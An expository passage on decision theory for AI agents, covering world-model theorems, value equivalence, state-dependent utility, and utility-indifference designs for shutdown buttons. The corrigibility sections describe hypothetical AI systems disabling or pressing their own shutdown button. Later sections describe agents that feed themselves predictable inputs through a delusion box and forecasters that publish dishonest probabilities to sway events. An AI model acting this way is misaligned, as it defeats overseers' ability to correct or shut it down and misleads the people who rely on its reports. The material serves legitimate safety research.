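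Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, if an agent has zero regret under every such intervention, its decisions determine the whole causal network among the variables that influence its utility, including those it can't observe. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate network, which may omit some weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct network can work out decisions with low regret.

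An observer can extract a probability from a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a doctor gives an antibiotic when the chance of a bacterial infection is at least 0.5, and the observer knows this threshold from her utilities. Among her usual patients, a fraction *r* have the infection. She then hears of wards where a fraction *m* of the patients certainly have it because of an accident, and the rest are like her usual ones. The chance of infection for a patient on such a ward is *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*. If she begins prescribing when *m* reaches 0.375, the observer can solve 0.375 + 0.625*r* = 0.5 and conclude that she puts *r* at 0.2. If 0.2 is the true figure, a doctor who switches at any other value of *m* will make the wrong decision on some wards. The proof uses the same kind of search to find the mixture of interventions at which the best decision changes.

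Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 very small, randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two binary hidden variables. The method recovered approximate networks from agents with limited regret. The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable, which no real doctor could do. An agent that copes with fewer interventions may have a less complete model.

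Even a perfect agent may know nothing about variables that don't affect its utility. The words "almost all" also exclude some finely balanced cases. For example, suppose an agent's utility is the amount it wins, and a variable changes the spread of its winnings but never their average. Then we can't tell from the agent's choices whether it knows about that variable.

### Success at many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always sees which state it is in. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

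The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent is rational or that its designers gave it a model. They prove that an observer who knows only how it acts on each goal can calculate an estimate *P̂* of every probability, with an error of at most

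$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. Its goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than *k* times. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so a perfect robot presses blue when *k* is 2 and red when *k* is 3. An observer who sees it switch to red at 3 divides 3 by 10 and estimates the door's chance of opening at 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of up to 0.5 may accept an alternative that is half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it might switch to red at 2, 3 or 4, and the observer can only place the probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Longer sequences of pushes narrow the range.

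The table applies the formula to an event whose true probability is 0.5. Each figure is the largest error that the bound allows.

| goal depth | never worse than the best agent (δ = 0) | half as successful (δ = 0.5) | a tenth as successful (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An agent that achieves goals of depth 1,001 at only a tenth of the best possible rate must therefore be about as accurate as a perfect agent at depth 101. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If the true probability is 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.014, so the bound doesn't rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible.

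At a depth of one, the formula gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove that agents that only pursue goals they can reach in one step really are exempt. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If it has two keys, it will try the first one whether their chances of opening the door are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. It can be optimal at every one-step goal while its choices put no limits on any particular probability. The doctor also makes only one decision at a time, but she has to get it right on every altered ward, so she can't rely on a ranking alone.

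Richens and colleagues ran their experiment in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave their agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and tested them on goals of depth 10 to 600. With 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.171 on average. With 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. These errors are low given that every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them.

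However, each agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but not that agents designed without a model acquire one. A network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello provides some evidence that they do. According to Richens and Everitt, the network formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match. But the network only predicted moves and had no goals in the game.

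The 2025 theorem applies to agents that see the whole state of their environment, and its proof assumes that they don't randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes these restrictions, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues similar results for decisions under uncertainty. If these extensions hold, Brooks's position becomes harder to defend for agents with many long-term goals, though it can still be right about a robot that only has to avoid walls.

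### Two models with the same policy

How wrong can a model be without costing the agent anything? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn to maximise reward over time. To evaluate an action, such an agent adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states that might follow, usually with a discount for delay. The model's probabilities enter the calculation only through that average. If two models give the same rewards, they are value equivalent for a value function *v* and a set of actions when

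$$\sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for every state and every action in the set. Grimm and colleagues state the condition more generally, for sets of policies and value functions.

Suppose a ferry captain has to choose between two channels. The south channel is slow but safe, and is worth 6 to her. In the north channel she may meet seals, open water or a sandbar. Seals and open water are worth 10 each, since she doesn't care about seals, and the sandbar is worth 0.

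| north channel | seals | open water | sandbar | expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true probabilities | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8 |
| captain's model | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8 |

The captain's model is badly wrong about what she will see. Her expected Brier penalty for predicting seals is 0.45, when an accurate forecaster would expect 0.09. Yet she takes the north channel and does as well as a captain with perfect predictions. Like the walker's choice about her umbrella, the captain's choice also stays the same despite some error about the sandbar, up to an estimate of 0.4. Value equivalence is stricter because it requires the expected values to match exactly, but it still allows errors about things that matter if they cancel out. For example, if arriving early is worth 10, on time 5 and late 0, a model that gives early and late arrival a 50 per cent chance each has the same expected value as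 one in which the boat is always on time.

Now suppose the captain starts running wildlife tours, on which seeing seals is worth 10 and seeing anything else is worth nothing. She knows that the chance of seeing seals in the south channel is 0.3, so a tour there has an expected value of 3. Her model gives the north channel an expected value of 7, but the true value is 1. She therefore sends the tourists north and loses 2 in expectation on every tour, because of an error that did her no harm when she ran only the ferry.

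Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly additional value functions rule out wrong models. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities have 1,900 free dimensions. If the model has to give the right average for every action, each new value function that isn't a combination of the earlier ones adds 100 constraints. With ten such functions, the set of adequate models has at most 1,000 dimensions, and with twenty only the true model is left. A function that is a combination of earlier ones rules out nothing new, so a hundred similar goals may constrain a model less than ten varied ones.

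An agent with limited memory may even benefit from inaccuracy. Grimm and colleagues compared models fitted to predict the next state with models fitted to give the right values, in two small grid-based tasks and one of balancing a pole on a cart. They restricted how complex the models could be, then used each model to find a policy and tested that policy in the real environment. Models fitted to values generally led to better policies, especially under tight restrictions, because they did not use capacity on details irrelevant to the task. They argue that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also allows that models may represent different parts of the world depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

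### How much inaccuracy a competent agent can afford

The world-model theorems and value equivalence are compatible because they concern different ranges of goals. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that must do well at goals involving every state and action, so it can't be badly wrong about anything except rare events. The captain had one goal, which didn't depend on seals, so her predictions about them could be almost anything. An agent's choices need not depend on how accurate its predictions are about matters irrelevant to all its goals, but there are fewer such matters as its goals become more varied.

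A competent agent can still be ignorant of parts of its environment. The proof recovers the probability that a particular door will open only if the agent is competent at goals that involve opening that door. An agent may be excellent at thousands of other tasks and have no idea about the door. Some causal knowledge can also be useless, however many goals the agent has. Suppose a barometer always falls at the same moment as the wind rises. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal at every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. It needs that knowledge only if someone might interfere with one of them, for instance by tampering with the barometer, and in that case the 2024 theorem applies.

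These results concern the predictions implicit in an agent's choices, which may differ from those it states. The captain could tell her passengers that seals are rare and still plan her tours as if they were common. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows what it contains. They also consider an agent that does well according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same method then recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes, much as Savage's theorem recovers an agent's probabilities from its preferences. An observer therefore has to measure an agent's success in the world to learn whether its predictions are accurate, because consistent behaviour shows only which predictions it acts on.

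## Can an agent act as if it predicted something it does not believe?

The doctor's prescriptions revealed her estimate of the infection rate only because the observer already knew her utilities. If he also had to infer her utilities from her prescriptions, he could not tell whether she thinks the infection is common, or thinks it is rare but dreads leaving it untreated. Expected utility depends only on the product of each outcome's probability and utility, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. An agent can therefore make all the same choices as an agent with different beliefs.

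### The same choices from different beliefs

Take an agent with probabilities *P*(*s*) and utilities *u*(*a*,*s*), and choose any positive weight *w*(*s*) for each state. Multiply each probability by its state's weight, then divide the results by their total, *N*, so that they add up to 1 again. Finally, divide each utility by the weight of its state:

$$q(s) = \frac{w(s)P(s)}{N}, \qquad \tilde u(a,s) = \frac{u(a,s)}{w(s)}, \qquad N = \sum_s w(s)P(s)$$

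The weights cancel in the new expected utility:

$$\sum_s q(s)\,\tilde u(a,s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Every act's expected utility is now the old one divided by *N*, so the acts keep their ranking and the agent makes the same choices. In the umbrella problem with a 0.4 chance of rain, give rain a weight of 1/6 and dry weather a weight of 1:

| | original walker | reweighted walker |
|---|---|---|
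| probability of rain | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| utility without umbrella (dry, rain) | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| utility with umbrella (dry, rain) | 7, 7 | 7, 42 |
| expected utility without umbrella | 6 | 9 |
| expected utility with umbrella | 7 | 10.5 |

The original walker thinks rain is fairly likely, while the reweighted walker thinks it is unlikely but cares a lot about having an umbrella if it rains. Both take the umbrella, and they would also accept the same bets on the weather, provided money is worth six times as much to the reweighted walker in the rain.

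Savage's theorem gives an agent a single set of probabilities because Savage assumed that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. A ten-pound note then can't be worth more in the rain, so all the weights must be equal and only the original probabilities remain. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane objected in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that an agent's preferences do not establish this assumption. Their example, as Baccelli (2019) explains it in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, uses two currencies.

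Suppose a dollar will buy either one euro or half a euro tomorrow. A trader is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if the dollar is strong and a bet that pays $100 if it is weak. If she values $100 equally at both rates, she must think the two rates equally likely. But if she spends her money in euros, the prize is worth twice as much to her when the dollar is strong, so she must give a strong dollar a probability of 1/3. An analyst applying Savage's method would get 1/2 with dollar prizes and 1/3 with euro prizes, although the trader's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms either way.

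*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if an agent has beliefs that a probability measure can describe, nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities represent them. We could ask the trader what she believes, but that means giving up Savage's attempt to define belief by choice alone. Decoupled choice also requires giving up that attempt.

The two walkers can choose differently if they can influence the weather. If both carry umbrellas, the original walker gets 7 whether or not it rains, so she would pay nothing to change the weather. The reweighted walker gets 42 if it rains and 7 if it stays dry, so she would pay to seed the clouds. Their choices can differ here because *N* is the same for every act only if the acts don't change the probabilities. The economist Jacques Drèze developed this idea in 1961. Baccelli proves that if an agent can influence the states in enough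 different ways, its choices can reveal its probabilities completely, although the proof excludes utilities that depend on the state differently for each act.

### Probability as a measure of caring

An agent's choices can't separate how likely it thinks a state is from how much it cares about that state, perhaps because these are the same thing. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, considers this possibility. He treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and compares four accounts of what the weights mean. They could be beliefs about which world is real or, if all possible worlds are real, beliefs about which one the agent is in. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much the agent cares about it.

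All four accounts seem arbitrary to Wei Dai, because the agent needs some weights before it has observed anything. He leans towards the last account because an agent is allowed to have arbitrary values. A commenter objects that if weights are a matter of preference, he might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior under which everything turns out well for him. The reply is that the commenter's preferences aren't like that. Even if someone convinced him that all possible worlds were real, he probably wouldn't put his savings into lottery tickets, which suggests that he already cares more about the simple worlds in which tickets usually lose.

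On this account, an agent's starting weights can't be inaccurate, any more than a taste for jazz can. Evidence still matters, because it rules out worlds, and the agent can still make mistakes in working out what follows from its weights. But being certain that an event won't happen would be the same as not caring at all about the worlds in which it does. The distinction between probabilities and utilities remains useful to engineers, who can build a machine that stores them separately and change one without the other.

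### Making an agent ignore an event

A designer can multiply an agent's utilities in some state by *w* without changing its probabilities. The agent then behaves as if it had multiplied the probability of that state by *w*. At *w* = 0, all acts are worth the same in that state, so the agent behaves as if the state were impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this effective disbelief.

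Let *R* be the reward the agent would normally receive, and *Z* the event it should ignore. The designer replaces *R* with a constant *c* whenever *Z* happens. If *Z* has probability *z*, the expected reward from an act *a* is

$$E[R' \mid a] = z\,c + (1-z)\,E[R \mid \text{not } Z,\, a]$$

If *z* is the same for every act and less than 1, the agent can affect only the last factor. It therefore picks the act with the highest expected *R* given that *Z* does not happen. An agent certain that *Z* will not happen would pick the same act. Armstrong and O'Rourke require *Z* to be "unriggable", meaning that its probability does not depend on the agent's behaviour.

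They illustrate this with a fair coin, where *Z* is the event that it lands heads. The agent is offered a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $1 million on heads. An ordinary agent that values only money would refuse, because it expects to lose $499,999.50. If the designer has fixed the reward for heads, the bet adds $1 to the reward for tails and takes nothing from the reward for heads. The agent still assigns heads a probability of 0.5, so it expects to gain 50 cents and accepts. It would bet on tails at any odds.

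However, the agent might not announce that probability. If its reward for an accurate forecast is part of *R*, the constant replaces that reward whenever the coin lands heads. The forecast then affects the agent's reward only on tails, so the agent does best to forecast a zero chance of heads. The designer must reward the forecast separately, whichever way the coin lands, to get the true figure. The agent will then announce an even chance and still bet everything on tails.

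Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example shows why a designer might want effective disbelief. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink, then works at the bar. It gains 1 for serving a customer with a wristband, loses 1 for serving one without, and loses 1 each time it asks for identification. Humans check one customer in a hundred, correct any wristband mistake and fine the robot 1 for it. Half the customers are adults, and the robot's guess from their appearance is right two times in three. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns an expected reward of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 for following its guess.

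To change this, the designer makes the robot's reward constant whenever no human checks the customer. The robot now plans as if there will always be a check. On that assumption, refusing a wristband has an expected reward of 0, while giving one has an expected reward of 1/3 if the customer looks adult and −1/3 if the customer looks too young. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to customers who look adult, although it knows that 99 per cent of them will go unchecked.

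### The costs of ignoring an event

Effective disbelief does not lower the agent's expected utility, but it may greatly harm the owner. Suppose an agent manages a riverside warehouse, and if there is a flood, its reward is the same whatever it does. It won't spend a penny on sandbags, and it will sell flood insurance to the neighbours for a penny. The probability of a flood makes no difference to these choices. Even if the agent believes a flood is 99 per cent likely, it plans only for the case in which there is no flood.

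Ignoring one event also distorts how the agent acts on related facts. Suppose a bank's books are equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the chance of a run is 0.1 if they are sound and 0.5 if they are not. The overall chance of a run is 0.3, as in the earlier example. An agent that ignores runs acts on the probabilities that hold if no run occurs, so it treats the books as sound with probability 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. So it will trust the books too much, even though its designer only meant it to ignore the run. The designer can avoid this by choosing an event unconnected to anything else the agent cares about, such as the outcome of a quantum measurement.

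### Giving the agent a false belief

A designer could get the same bets by simply setting the agent's probability for *Z* to zero. If the agent updates by conditionalisation, no evidence *e* can change this:

$$P(Z \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid Z)\,P(Z)}{P(e)} = 0$$

No evidence will change the belief, but enough evidence may remove its effects on the agent's behaviour. Suppose a coin has landed heads, but the agent is certain that it landed tails. The agent looks at photographs of the coin, and gives each one an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of showing the wrong side. It also allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a perfect illusion that makes every photograph show heads. After one photograph of heads, it thinks that photograph is probably just faulty. After three, it thinks three separate faults and a perfect illusion are equally likely. After four, it thinks the illusion is a thousand times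 more likely than four separate faults, so it expects the next photograph to show heads too.

From then on, the agent will bet on further photographs much as anyone else would, while remaining certain that the coin landed tails. The designer has lost most of her influence over its behaviour and has left it with strange beliefs about cameras. An agent with effective disbelief, by contrast, believes that the coin landed heads when it sees heads. But its reward is now constant, so it has no reason to prefer any act to another.

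### Keeping an agent indifferent to an event it can influence

The derivation of effective disbelief fails if the agent can change the probability of *Z*. The agent then has a reason to cause *Z* if the constant *c* is greater than the utility it expects if *Z* does not happen, and to prevent *Z* if *c* is smaller. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study this problem with an AI system with a shutdown button.

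Suppose the system expects its work to be worth 10 if nobody presses the shutdown button, receives *c* if someone does, and initially puts the chance of a press at 0.3. If *c* is 0, its expected utility is 7. If disabling the button reduces the value of its work by 1, doing so raises its expected utility to 9. If *c* is 20, its expected utility starts at 13. If behaving badly reduces the value of its work by 1 but raises the chance of a press to 0.9, doing so raises its expected utility to 18.9. Setting *c* to 10 removes both motives, but only for as long as the system expects its work to be worth 10. If it wins a lottery and can spend the money on its work, it will expect that work to be worth more than 10 and will again have a reason to disable the button.

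Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a compensation that changes with the agent's prospects. He imagines a person ready to blow up an AI system if it turns against humanity. A random event *X* determines whether the explosives will work, with *X* = 1 almost certain and meaning that they do. The designer leaves the system's utility *u* unchanged if *X* = 0. If *X* = 1, she replaces it with

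$$v = u - U_1 + U_0$$

Here *U*₁ and *U*₀ are the system's expected utilities if *X* were 1 and if *X* were 0, given everything that had happened up to that point. Subtracting *U*₁ and adding *U*₀ makes its expected utility *U*₀ in both cases. The system therefore decides as if *X* = 1 could not happen, and gains nothing by making it more or less likely.

Suppose rebellion is worth 10 to the system if the explosives fail and 0 if they work, while cooperation is worth 6. An ordinary maximiser would cooperate, at least until it could seize the detonator. With Armstrong's utilities, rebellion is worth 10 whether or not the explosives work, so the system rebels. It probably won't seize the detonator first, because that would complicate its plan and make failure more likely. The compensation leaves people able to stop the system, although it doesn't make the system any friendlier.

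Unlike a constant reward, this compensation preserves the system's preferences after *X* = 1, because it changes the utility of every outcome that follows a given history by the same amount. Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement for *X* so that its probability stays fixed. If the system could work out in advance that *X* = 0 was impossible, calculating *U*₀ would require it to divide zero by zero. The wiki article *utility indifference* describes his paper as the first technical proposal for any part of the shutdown problem, but an unsuccessful one.

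### Problems with the compensated shutdown button

Soares and colleagues analyse a version in which people decide whether to press the button. The system first acts, then sees whether anyone has pressed it, and then acts again. Its utility is *U*<sub>N</sub>, which represents its normal goals, if nobody presses the button. If someone does, its utility is *U*<sub>S</sub>, which rewards a safe shutdown, plus a compensation that makes the two cases equal in expectation. The value of a first act *a* is then

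$$E[U \mid a] = E[U_N \mid \text{button not pressed},\, a]$$

The system shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't accept any loss, as measured by its normal goals, merely to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, the system acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody will. Soares and colleagues object to two consequences of this.

The system has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it writes software for construction machinery, and its work will be worth 100 if the machinery ignores the shutdown button but only 99 if the machinery obeys. If someone presses the button, the shutdown utility is 0 for a safe halt and −1,000 for a runaway machine. Adding the compensation, which is 99 for the safe halt and 1,100 for the runaway machine, brings the totals to 99 and 100. The system therefore builds machinery that ignores the button,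 however severe the penalty.

The system may also press its own button when it gets bad news. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given an unpressed button is 10. The compensation makes the outcome worth 10 if the button is pressed too, so the system builds the arm. If it had no way to press the button itself, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press it.

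Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of encouraging agents to manage the news. They think reasoning differently about counterfactuals might remove the motive to build the arm. The machinery problem seems harder to them, because the compensation that makes the system indifferent to the button also cancels the penalty for losing control of the machinery. They note that Armstrong's version avoids that problem but still leads to bad gambles.

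### Armstrong's later designs

Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, developed several alternatives. His paper with O'Rourke applies effective disbelief only to unriggable events. This rules out the arm, because an agent that could build it could change the chance of the event. The restriction does not prevent ruinous bets, and it excludes ordinary shutdown buttons, because an agent can usually influence whether people press them.

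Armstrong and O'Rourke sometimes replace an event that the agent can influence with a related one that it can't. For example, they can reward the robot for serving customers who would have had a wristband if it had always asked for identification, rather than customers who actually have one. That depends only on a customer's age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. But people also lose a means of controlling the robot, because giving or removing a wristband no longer changes its reward.

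*All the indifference designs* describes another of Armstrong's proposals, in which the agent takes account only of rare random events that stop its shutdown button from working. The agent then compares a world in which people press the button and it works with one in which they press it and nothing happens. The designer wanted a comparison with a world in which people choose not to press it. People who have just found that the button is broken may behave very differently from people who chose not to press it, so the agent may prepare for the wrong situation.

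The post's preferred design corrects for the agent's own influence on the chance of a press but lets that chance change when the agent observes something new. This correction can push the adjusted probabilities below 0 or above 1. The designer can add constraints to prevent that, or treat the adjustments as extra rewards, which may leave the agent with a strange mixture of goals.

Compensation may also be unstable. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent whose compensation exactly cancels its expected later reward would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full amount, so that the agent has a small reason to keep the arrangement. The agent would no longer be perfectly indifferent, but would probably behave the same way.

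### Which kinds of indifference the method achieves

Effective disbelief gives an agent decoupled choice with respect to one prediction. The warehouse agent acts the same way whether it puts the chance of a flood at 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Its present choice is already the best one if there will be no flood, and all its choices are equally good if there will be one. By Good's theorem, even a perfect flood forecast is therefore worth nothing to it. It would still value a forecast of next year's rents, because rents affect its reward when there is no flood.

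The method works whether or not the agent's normal reward includes a term for accuracy, so it does not require indifference in aim. It also does not make the agent indifferent to steering in general. If the agent earned a bonus for accurate forecasts of bank runs, ignoring floods would not stop it from trying to influence depositors. To prevent this, the designer would need to make it ignore the event through which its forecasts affect the world. In a counterfactual oracle, the designer does this by applying effective disbelief to the event that someone reads the forecast.

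## Will an agent scored on accuracy change the world to fit its forecasts?

An agent whose only goal is to predict accurately has a reason to study the world, because studying improves its predictions. It also has a reason to make the world simpler, if it can, because a simpler world is easier to predict.

### Prediction-seeking agents

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider what such an agent would do if it could control its own senses. Their agents are variations on AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that learns by ruling out possible environments. Between each agent and its surroundings they place a "delusion box", which can replace anything the agent would have observed with something else. The agent writes the box's program. They compare four types of agent:

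| agent | source of utility | use of the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement-learning | a reward signal among its observations | sets the signal to its maximum |
| goal-seeking | observations that show its goal achieved | displays those observations |
| prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | displays a predictable sequence |
| knowledge-seeking | ruling out possible environments | does not use it consistently |

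The prediction-seeking agent might program its delusion box to show an endless row of zeros and then predict zeros. This lets it avoid a limited number of errors. If the agent initially gives its true environment a probability of *P*, it makes about −log₂ *P* errors while learning that environment, because each error eliminates at least half of the possibilities it still considers. Suppose *P* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined probability of 2⁻²⁰. The agent will make about 20 errors before it is confident that it has a box, and it can then avoid the other 80 by observing only the zeros.

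The knowledge-seeking agent learns most from observations it did not expect. The box shows only what the agent has programmed, so watching it doesn't help the agent rule out any hypotheses. The prediction-seeking agent also seems to value truth, but its utility depends only on predicting correctly, which is easier when there is less to predict.

Ring and Orseau offer informal arguments for these claims rather than full proofs, and at first they assume that the agents can't die. If the environment can alter an agent's code, a prediction-seeking agent that sees only zeros may not notice a threat to its existence, so it has to accept some unpredictable observations to survive.

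### The dark room

Psychologists and philosophers have argued about a similar problem in human minds. Predictive processing theories hold that the mind's basic aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, ask why people then don't stay in a dark, silent room where nothing surprising happens. Hunger doesn't adequately explain why they would leave because, as the philosopher Colin Klein points out, someone lying in the room could accurately predict becoming hungrier and then dying.

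One reply is that exploring now can reduce errors later. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that curiosity follows from minimising prediction error over a long enough period. This explains some behaviour, but Sun and Firestone doubt that it explains why people dance or ride rollercoasters.

The main reply is that surprise depends on what an agent expects of itself. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), most agents would be very surprised to find themselves shut in a dark room, because evolution and experience have given them other expectations. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark add in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions about the body are innate and held with high precision. A thirsty person therefore drinks instead of revising the prediction that she will have enough water.

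Sun and Firestone worry that this reply could explain any behaviour, so that none could count against the theory. For example, it could explain giving to charity as the result of people predicting that they will do good deeds. They compare the reply to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which the linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

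The mathematical version in Levine (2026), *Math for AI Safety*, shows more clearly what the reply adds. The agent has a "goal distribution" *g*, which gives high probability to observations it would like to receive. The surprise of an observation *x* is −log *g*(*x*), however confidently the agent predicted it. If *g* gives a full stomach a probability of 0.9 and an empty one 0.1, the surprise is 0.1 for a full stomach and 2.3 for an empty one (with natural logarithms). Minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility with log *g* as the utility. The full theory also rewards the agent for observations it expects to be informative. Levine notes that if the agent's own predictions replaced *g*, minimising surprise would send it to the dark room.

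The reply therefore works for people, but it relies on their valuing things other than accuracy, such as food and company. An agent that values only accuracy would still choose the dark room unless exploring improved its later predictions enough to outweigh the errors it made while exploring.

### Learning a fact or overwriting it

An agent can change the thing it has to predict, as well as what it sees (the delusion box) or where it is (the dark room). Csaky (2026) proves in a working draft, *Prediction and Empowerment*, that an agent can predict perfectly either by identifying the relevant hidden facts or by controlling the target enough to determine its value.

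Suppose an agent must predict where a dial with 1,024 equally likely settings will be set at noon. It can learn the current setting, which requires ten bits of information, and leave the dial alone. Or it can turn the dial to zero just before noon and predict zero, without ever learning where the dial was. Both methods earn a perfect score. Csaky shows that an agent rewarded only for its final prediction may overwrite the target, leaving arbitrarily many bits about its original state unknown. He gives the example of a language system that makes a user's later answers predictable by restricting the user to a narrow set of options, and so never learns what the user wanted.

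Which method is easier depends on the agent's resources, because learning the setting requires enough memory to store it and overwriting it requires enough control over the dial. The wording of the question also matters. If the agent has to say where the dial was at nine o'clock, turning it at noon won't help, so it has to learn the original setting or find a record of it.

### The best forecast of a bank run

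The bank's forecaster has much less control than these agents. She can't lock the bank's doors, and she influences depositors only through the probability *p* that she publishes. The true probability of a run is then *q* = 0.30 + 0.25*p*. If she cares only about her Brier score, she wants to minimise her expected penalty:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = 0.3 - 0.35p + 0.5p^2$$

The expected penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.35. But when she publishes 0.35, the true probability *q* becomes 0.3875, so her forecast is too low. The only forecast that is correct once published is 0.40, because 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.40. The table splits the expected penalty into the part due to misreporting, (*p* − *q*)², and the part due to the event's uncertainty, *q*(1 − *q*).

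| published forecast | true probability | misreporting | uncertainty | total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3750 | 0.00562 | 0.23438 | 0.24000 |
| 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | 0.23875 |
| 0.40 | 0.4000 | 0 | 0.24000 | 0.24000 |
| 0.50 | 0.4250 | 0.00562 | 0.24438 | 0.25000 |

At 0.40 she can improve her score by being slightly dishonest. The misreporting penalty is the square of the error, so a small error adds very little, while the uncertainty term starts to fall immediately. Lowering the forecast from 0.40 to 0.39 reduces the uncertainty term by about 0.0005 and adds less than 0.0001 for misreporting. She keeps lowering it until the next step would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the uncertainty term. In this example, the correct forecast of 0.40 scores no better than a forecast of 0.30, which she would publish if she ignored her influence completely.

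Publishing a forecast also gives her a stake in what happens. Once she has announced 0.35, her penalty will be 0.4225 if there is a run and 0.1225 if there isn't, so she would rather the bank survived. In general, her penalty is 1 − 2*p* higher if there is a run. If her influence has slope α (here 0.25), the best forecast between 0 and 1 balances this stake against the cost of misreporting:

$$2(q-p) = \alpha(1-2p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q - p = \alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)$$

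Her error is therefore her influence multiplied by how far her forecast is from 0.50. She has no stake at 0.50, and her stake grows as her forecast becomes more confident. The same stake may lead her to act after publishing, for example by persuading depositors to keep their money in the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier research on forecasters who manipulate events in this way.

Depositors may welcome the forecast of 0.35, because it makes a run slightly less likely than the correct forecast would. But suppose the bank is weaker, with a 0.50 chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The correct forecast is then about 0.67, but the forecast with the best expected score is 0.75, which raises the true probability of a run to 0.6875. The forecaster pushes the event towards whichever outcome is already more likely, without any preference for or against bank runs themselves.

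The incentive in the original example is small. Publishing 0.35 instead of 0.40 reduces the forecaster's penalty by only about half of one per cent, so a forecaster who maximises only approximately may never notice it. When the forecast has more influence, the distortion can be large. If the true probability of a run is 0.16 + 0.60*p*, the correct forecast is still 0.40, with an expected penalty of 0.24. But announcing that a run is impossible lowers both the true probability and the expected penalty to 0.16, so the forecaster minimises her penalty by announcing this even though she doesn't believe it.

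### Other proper scoring rules

Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues let the true probability be a general function of the published forecast, rather than a straight line. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a function for which that probability is the only correct forecast but some other forecast has a better expected score.

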